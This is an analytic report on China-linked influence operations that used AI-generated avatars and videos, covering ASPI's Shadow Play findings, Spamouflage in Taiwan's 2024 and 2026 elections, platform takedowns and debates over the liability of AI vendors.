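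On 14 December Synthesia disabled the account that one of the channels had used to make its avatars, saying it had breached the company's policy on news reporting. Synthesia did not have to determine who was behind the channel to enforce that policy. Disabling the account did not affect videos that were already finished. ASPI also wanted text-to-speech services and stock image suppliers to monitor more closely how customers used their products.

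Google, which owns YouTube, did not mention ASPI or list Shadow Play separately in its bulletin on influence operations for that quarter. The bulletin's only China-linked entry for December covers 1,953 YouTube channels and 52 blogs in a network Google had reported before. The ten channels could be among them, but that would fit poorly with ASPI's view that Shadow Play didn't behave like a known operation.

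Google's next bulletin contained a better match. In February 2024 Google removed 31 YouTube channels that criticised American technology and promoted Chinese technology in English. It linked them to China and listed them separately from the larger network it had long been investigating. Google didn't name ASPI, so the connection to Shadow Play is an inference from the subject, language and date.

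If the inference is right, Google's finding supports both ASPI's suspicion that the operator was Chinese and the researchers' belief that they had found only part of the network. Only 11 of their 30 channels remained after the December removals, so at least 20 of the 31 must have been outside their list. But Google didn't specify in the entry whether the link was to the Chinese government, a company or private individuals.

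Google also closed two accounts for buying ads and one AdSense account, through which Google pays publishers for showing ads. The AdSense account suggests that somebody had at least arranged to earn money, but it doesn't show how much they earned or whether money was the purpose of the channels.

Google's data could also help establish whether the views and subscribers were real, artificially inflated or a mixture, which ASPI left open. The researchers saw signs of genuine viewers in the comments, and the BeiDou story spread on X, whereas Spamouflage rarely attracts much of an audience. Neither bulletin gives viewing figures. Even genuine views would not show whether anyone changed their mind, since people who already admire Chinese technology are probably the most likely to watch videos about it.

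### The French-language channels

ASPI suspected from the start that the network also operated in languages other than English, and had seen similar channels in Indonesian. In January 2024, ASPI and the French newspaper Le Monde identified more than ten in French. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Shadow Play' YouTube Channels Spread Pro-China Disinformation* (2024) reports that the channels had been active since mid-2023, with thousands of videos and millions of views. YouTube removed several at ASPI's request.

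Two months later Google removed 33 French-language channels that supported China and criticised the West, along with three AdSense accounts. It linked them to individuals in Cameroon and Haiti. As with the English channels, Google named neither ASPI nor Le Monde, but its description fits closely. The DFRLab researchers also thought the African channels they studied, including the one they traced to a Cameroonian agency, resembled those Le Monde had found.

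If Google's 33 channels include Le Monde's, people outside China ran at least some of what ASPI had treated as an extension of Shadow Play. They may have worked for a Chinese client, which would fit ASPI's idea of a contractor. Or they may have noticed that videos praising China attracted viewers and made their own. Google did not say who, if anyone, had paid them. For the French channels, the commercial explanation is at least as plausible as the political one. The resemblance between the French and English videos isn't enough to show that they had the same operator.

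### Disclosure and the networks that followed

ASPI recommended that social media and technology companies require users to disclose AI-generated audio, video and images, and ban the use of their services in influence operations. YouTube now requires creators to disclose realistic content altered or generated with AI. This rule applies more clearly to a fake news presenter or an invented explosion than to an artificial voice reading over stock footage, the format of most Shadow Play videos.

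The rule also depends largely on uploaders being honest. DFRLab found no disclosure on the 26 channels it examined apart from the label that YouTube adds to automatic dubbing, even though five of them had AI-generated news presenters. On 23 March 2026, 23 of the channels were still active. A label would also not have answered the main question about Shadow Play, which is who paid for the videos, because it only shows how a video was made.

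In May 2026 researchers from Europe and Asia reported a network they compared directly with Shadow Play. In *The Infinite Slop Machine*, Neylan, Nazari and colleagues identified at least 29 YouTube accounts and analysed more than 7,300 videos from March to December 2025. Many of the videos still had the watermark of InVideo, an AI video generator. Five of the channels opened on the same day in June 2025 and published their first videos two days later, at almost the same time.

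One group of channels targeted Canadians and attacked US tariffs. Another focused on the Philippines and reported naval clashes with Malaysia that both countries' navies denied. Some videos had close to a million views, although channels in the Philippine group usually had only 1,000 to 4,000 subscribers. Neylan and colleagues call the network an influence operation, but they found no conclusive link to a state and could not tell whether the operators wanted influence or revenue. They suggest that the operators might be building an audience for later political messages, though a business would build its audience in much the same way.

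Neylan and colleagues argue that removing accounts is not enough when operators can replace them almost instantly. They want YouTube to look for videos with the same meaning in different words and for channels that synchronize their posts. They also argue that the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, already requires similar measures, and that YouTube had fair warning from Shadow Play.

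YouTube has been removing AI-generated videos more aggressively, but still partly in response to outsiders. Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, reported that in September 2026 YouTube acted against accounts from Tani's investigation within days of its publication. Broader enforcement has also drawn complaints. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, and that people who make their own videos without appearing on camera said the crackdown was penalising them too.

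## AI news presenters in Taiwan's 2024 election

In the days before Taiwan's presidential election on 13 January 2024, Spamouflage posted a large number of YouTube videos in which AI news presenters attacked the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, called this the network's largest campaign with generative AI that Google had seen. Spamouflage had been trying out such presenters for about a year, and Graphika, not ASPI, first reported them.

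Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes two videos that Spamouflage accounts had promoted in late 2022. The presenters, a man and a woman, appeared as anchors for "Wolf News", an apparently invented outlet. One video criticised American inaction on gun violence and the other recommended cooperation between China and the United States. The researchers first took the presenters for paid actors, but a reverse image search found the same two people in unrelated advertisements, including one for freight brokers in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Synthesia, whose avatars later appeared in Shadow Play, offered both to customers as "Jason" and "Anna".

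The search worked because these were stock avatars, and every customer who chooses Jason adds another video of him online. Because any customer can choose him, recognising Jason identifies the software but doesn't narrow down who used it.

Synthesia offered lifelike presenters through subscriptions starting at $30 a month, but the scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, and Graphika found no Wolf News video with more than 300 views.

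### The "Secret History" videos

Albert Zhang, who also worked on the Honey Badger study, analysed the Taiwan campaign in ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). From 2 January, Spamouflage accounts promoted a 318-page document called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", which falsely accused her of corruption and promiscuity. Between 4 and 10 January, their YouTube channels posted at least 490 videos about it. Butler's figure of thousands includes comments as well as videos.

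Some presenters looked real at first glance, while others were obviously computer animations. The operators also left links under other people's YouTube videos and sent links to prominent Chinese-language commentators. The avatars let the operators turn a document that few voters would read into hundreds of videos. Butler notes that Spamouflage prepares material in advance for events it can anticipate, so the operators may not have needed to make the videos quickly.

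Other posts attacked candidates from Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The most common claim was that the party's presidential candidate, Lai Ching-te, and his running mate had secretly agreed to buy US$65 billion of American weapons in return for help with the election. ASPI found no authoritative report of such a deal.

ASPI again used the accounts' histories, which included attacks on Guo Wengui and Yan Limeng, to connect them to Spamouflage. The "Secret History" was also on Zenodo, a repository for research data where Spamouflage-linked operators had previously uploaded a document blaming the United States for Covid-19. Somebody had removed most of the file's metadata but left the name of WPS, a Chinese word processor. The accounts' posting hours matched Beijing's, but this is weak evidence because Taiwan is in the same time zone. Google's agreement that the channels belonged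 to Spamouflage is stronger evidence, because Google could compare them with tens of thousands of the network's channels that it had already removed.

### What the tools reveal

ASPI identified one presenter as an avatar that the US company D-ID offers only to paying subscribers. Another video appeared to come from Weta365, an app launched by the Chinese AI company Mobvoi. The operators had edited some of the videos in CapCut, an app made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

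So many people use CapCut that its use does little to identify who made a video. The D-ID avatar is a better lead because a subscription should leave a payment record, though only D-ID and its payment processor could check it. ASPI described the companies as "possibly complicit" but added that it was not suggesting D-ID had knowingly cooperated. The second statement fits the evidence better, because a company that sells avatars by subscription may not know who its customers are or how they intend to use the videos.

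ASPI was more suspicious of Mobvoi. Weta365's website advertised that Chinese police officers used the app for training videos, which ASPI thought implied that Mobvoi might be cooperating more deeply with China's security or intelligence services. The advertisement certainly implies that the police were customers, and Meta thinks people associated with Chinese law enforcement run Spamouflage. But an officer making a training film and a propagandist making a fake news bulletin could have bought the app independently. Google, which owns the platform that took the videos down, had also invested in Mobvoi.

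### The forged DNA test

A second network put out forgeries and supposed leaks instead of AI presenters. On 17 December 2023, an anonymous user of BreachForums, a hacker forum, posted supposedly leaked Taiwanese government documents. According to one, military intelligence was funding a podcast as part of a media war against China. Accounts on X shared the post at least 82 times. HK01, a Hong Kong news site founded by a pro-Beijing businessman, then covered similar documents that it had reportedly received by email.

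On 7 January another anonymous user uploaded a DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. ASPI agreed with Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers that the test was probably fake, since the numbers didn't line up in their columns and the conclusion was blank. Inauthentic accounts mentioned the "illegitimate son" nearly 20,000 times, including more than 13,000 times on the day before the election. The China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper that ASPI regards as close to Beijing, reported the allegation at about the same time.

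ASPI thought this network was "likely" connected to one that Meta had already traced to China. Almost all of this network's X accounts had retweeted the same account from Meta's list, and they posed as Indians who opposed India's government. One had posted in Chinese only once, about Lai's DNA test, and such an account's interest in a Taiwanese paternity scandal is hard to explain innocently. But Meta had described the retweeted account as one that the Chinese network had acquired, so a common supplier could explain the link, as with the casino accounts.

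The forgeries got into news outlets without an avatar. This fits the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, which reports that earlier in the campaign, until mid-December 2023, AI-generated fakes were less common than audio and video edited by older methods.

### How much effect it had

ASPI judged that the operations probably had a minimal impact on the integrity of the result. Lai won, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature, which ASPI attributed more to the cost of living and the party's domestic policies than to Beijing. That seems sensible, but the result can't confirm it, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the campaign. ASPI said the effect was difficult to assess and that more research on voters' opinions would help.

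It gave most of the credit to Taiwan's fact-checkers and other civil society groups. They may well have limited the damage from the DNA test. They are a less convincing explanation for the failure of the avatar videos, which few people seem to have seen. According to Butler, the videos got practically no engagement from real users.

Google's figures for 2023 show similarly low engagement across the whole network. The company disabled more than 57,000 Spamouflage channels, 80 per cent of which had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos it suspended, over 65 per cent had fewer than 100 views and 30 per cent had none. Almost all of the engagement came from other Spamouflage accounts.

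These figures mostly measure how poorly spam performed, because most of the network's output has no political message. They also predate the "Secret History", whose videos had only days to attract viewers before YouTube suspended the channels. Still, Shadow Play's average of about 26,700 views per video is much higher, though a few popular videos may have inflated it.

Researchers now disagree about whether Shadow Play's audience was real. In *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika study, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) say Shadow Play's videos failed to gain organic engagement. Some had no comments, and inauthentic accounts had probably written many of the comments on others. ASPI had seen signs of genuine viewers in the comments. Graphika's observation is a reason to doubt the view count, but many people watch YouTube videos without commenting.

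A view count also doesn't distinguish Taiwanese voters from people in other countries, or viewers who believed the video from those who laughed at it. It leaves out copies on other platforms and in private messages, and it is a poor measure of harassment, where the target may be the only viewer who matters.

### Removals, threat reports and liability

YouTube suspended all the channels that ASPI had found posting about the "Secret History". In 2023 Meta had published a list that included seven X accounts acquired by the Chinese network it had exposed, but X had suspended only one of them by the time of ASPI's analysis. Seven is a small sample, but X could have found these accounts on Meta's list without having to detect them itself.

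ASPI also wanted OpenAI to publish reports on the misuse of its products, as social media platforms did. OpenAI began reporting on covert influence operations that year, though nothing indicates that ASPI's request was the reason. *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), from OpenAI's May report, shows why such reports are useful. The operators had used OpenAI's models to write posts, summarise what critics of the Chinese government were saying and fix the code of a website that denounced dissidents as traitors. Outsiders could not have detected the code fixes from the finished website, because the models hadn't written its text.

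AI seemed to account for only a minority of the network's output. In one case the operators generated both a post attacking the dissident Cai Xia and all the replies to it. OpenAI's investigators were apparently the only people who had seen some of the posts. The operation was active on many platforms, but there was no evidence that outsiders had amplified it much, so OpenAI put it in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread.

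ASPI's most ambitious proposal was that governments should consider making companies such as Synthesia and D-ID liable for defamation or for facilitating electoral interference if they didn't vet their clients more rigorously. The proposal has some merit, because the company is often the only party that can see both the customer's account and the script, and voluntary rules had already failed. Wolf News appeared even though Synthesia said on its website that it did not tolerate political content and screened every video.

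But liability for defamation would require an avatar company to judge whether, say, a Taiwanese politician had taken a bribe. The easiest response would be to refuse anything political, including satire and true accusations. A narrower law could penalise companies that ignored warnings or failed to carry out the checks they advertised. Neither law would do much about Mobvoi, which is in China, or about models that operators run on their own computers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises using downloadable Chinese models in this way.

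### Better pictures, similar audiences

Spamouflage has better AI than it did in 2024, but most evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that its audience has not grown. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed well-documented Russian, Chinese and other operations and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but the content remained poor and few real people engaged with it. Their sample includes only operations that were caught, and clumsy operations are easier to catch.

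DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles attacking Tibetan exile politicians before a vote in April 2026. Some of the Facebook profiles had attacked the same leader in 2022 with much cruder images. The new images were better, but almost none of the posts attracted real users. The exception was a post in a Tibetan group that started an active discussion. Another post had more than 300 shares, all from within the network.

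DFRLab suggests that the posts may have failed because they came from ordinary profiles with limited reach. If so, better pictures would not have helped much, because the operators would still have lacked a way to reach Tibetans.

OpenAI's 2026 report describes two more groups of accounts, probably from China. One criticised American data centres, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy and also produced material in traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers. Most posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. OpenAI had reasons to draw attention to the campaign, because it has a stake in the debate over data centres and was itself a target of related accounts, but it reported that the campaign had failed.

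The operators of the first group probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write their work reports, and the Honey Badger spreadsheet also had "work report" in its title. Campaigns with hardly any viewers may continue partly because a contractor's client, or an official's superior, counts the posts. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, suggests that the aim is partly to distract people and make them doubt everything they see.

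Some recent operations do not need AI. Jao describes a network from China that criticised Taiwan's ruling party on several Facebook pages, which Meta reported removing in March 2026. Its operators seem to have done the work by hand. They used Taiwanese internet addresses to look local and spent $15,000 on advertisements, a more direct way to reach people than making a better avatar.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says AI-generated content is now almost standard in the operations it tracks. Meta argues that its defences still work because they look for suspicious behaviour, which convincing images don't hide. It expects this advantage to be temporary, since AI agents that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves could change how accounts behave.

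### Taiwan's local elections in November 2026

*九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarised an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter into fake videos before Taiwan's next round of voting. The investigation found much larger numbers than in 2024, with more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP and tens of millions of views since May 2025. More than half of the views came in the last four months before the election. The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Others showed Lai, by then president, in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes.

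Officials also reported nearly 2,700 China-linked accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, almost all of them less than four months old, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) says Meta removed them. After the vote, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, calculated that posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts had drawn more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

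So it is no longer safe to assume that nobody sees this material, but it is less clear how much of the change is due to AI. A face swap of a well-known politician is funnier and easier to share than a synthetic newsreader discussing a 318-page document, and a post on Threads may become popular more because the platform recommended it than because of how it was made.

There is good evidence of Chinese involvement in sharing the videos, but not necessarily in making them. Some of the accounts that spread them had links to a Chinese company that Taiwan's security authorities had previously accused of similar activity. Some claimed to be Taiwanese but used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan. In *Tackling doubt and distrust*, Chew (2026) reports that a senior police official found it hard to tell whether election disinformation came from China, and that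 145 of the cases Taiwan's police had handled involved 193 Taiwanese suspects.

### Open propaganda against Japan

Beijing can also run influence campaigns openly. ASPI's *Normalising disinformation*, written with Japan Nexus Intelligence, found that in 2025 China relied increasingly on embassies and state media to criticise Japan, whereas earlier campaigns had relied heavily on covert accounts. That November, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could compel Japan to respond militarily, the Chinese embassy in Australia posted four videos attacking her and Japan.

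ASPI offers plausible reasons for the change. Official accounts carry more authority, reach more people and have no secret to expose, while takedowns and researchers' reports have made covert networks less useful. Its main figure is less persuasive. On X and in news coverage, mentions of China's official name for its war against Japan rose from about 16,800 in 2024 to about 780,100 in the first ten months of 2025. But 2025 was the 80th anniversary of the end of that war, and Beijing held a military parade to mark it, so a large increase was likely anyway. The figure also doesn't measure covert activity, so it can't show that official accounts have replaced covert networks.

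ASPI expects the covert networks to continue. DFRLab found that the accounts that attacked Tibetan politicians also targeted Takaichi. Platforms have less to do about the open campaign, because an embassy that posts under its own name isn't hiding who runs the account.
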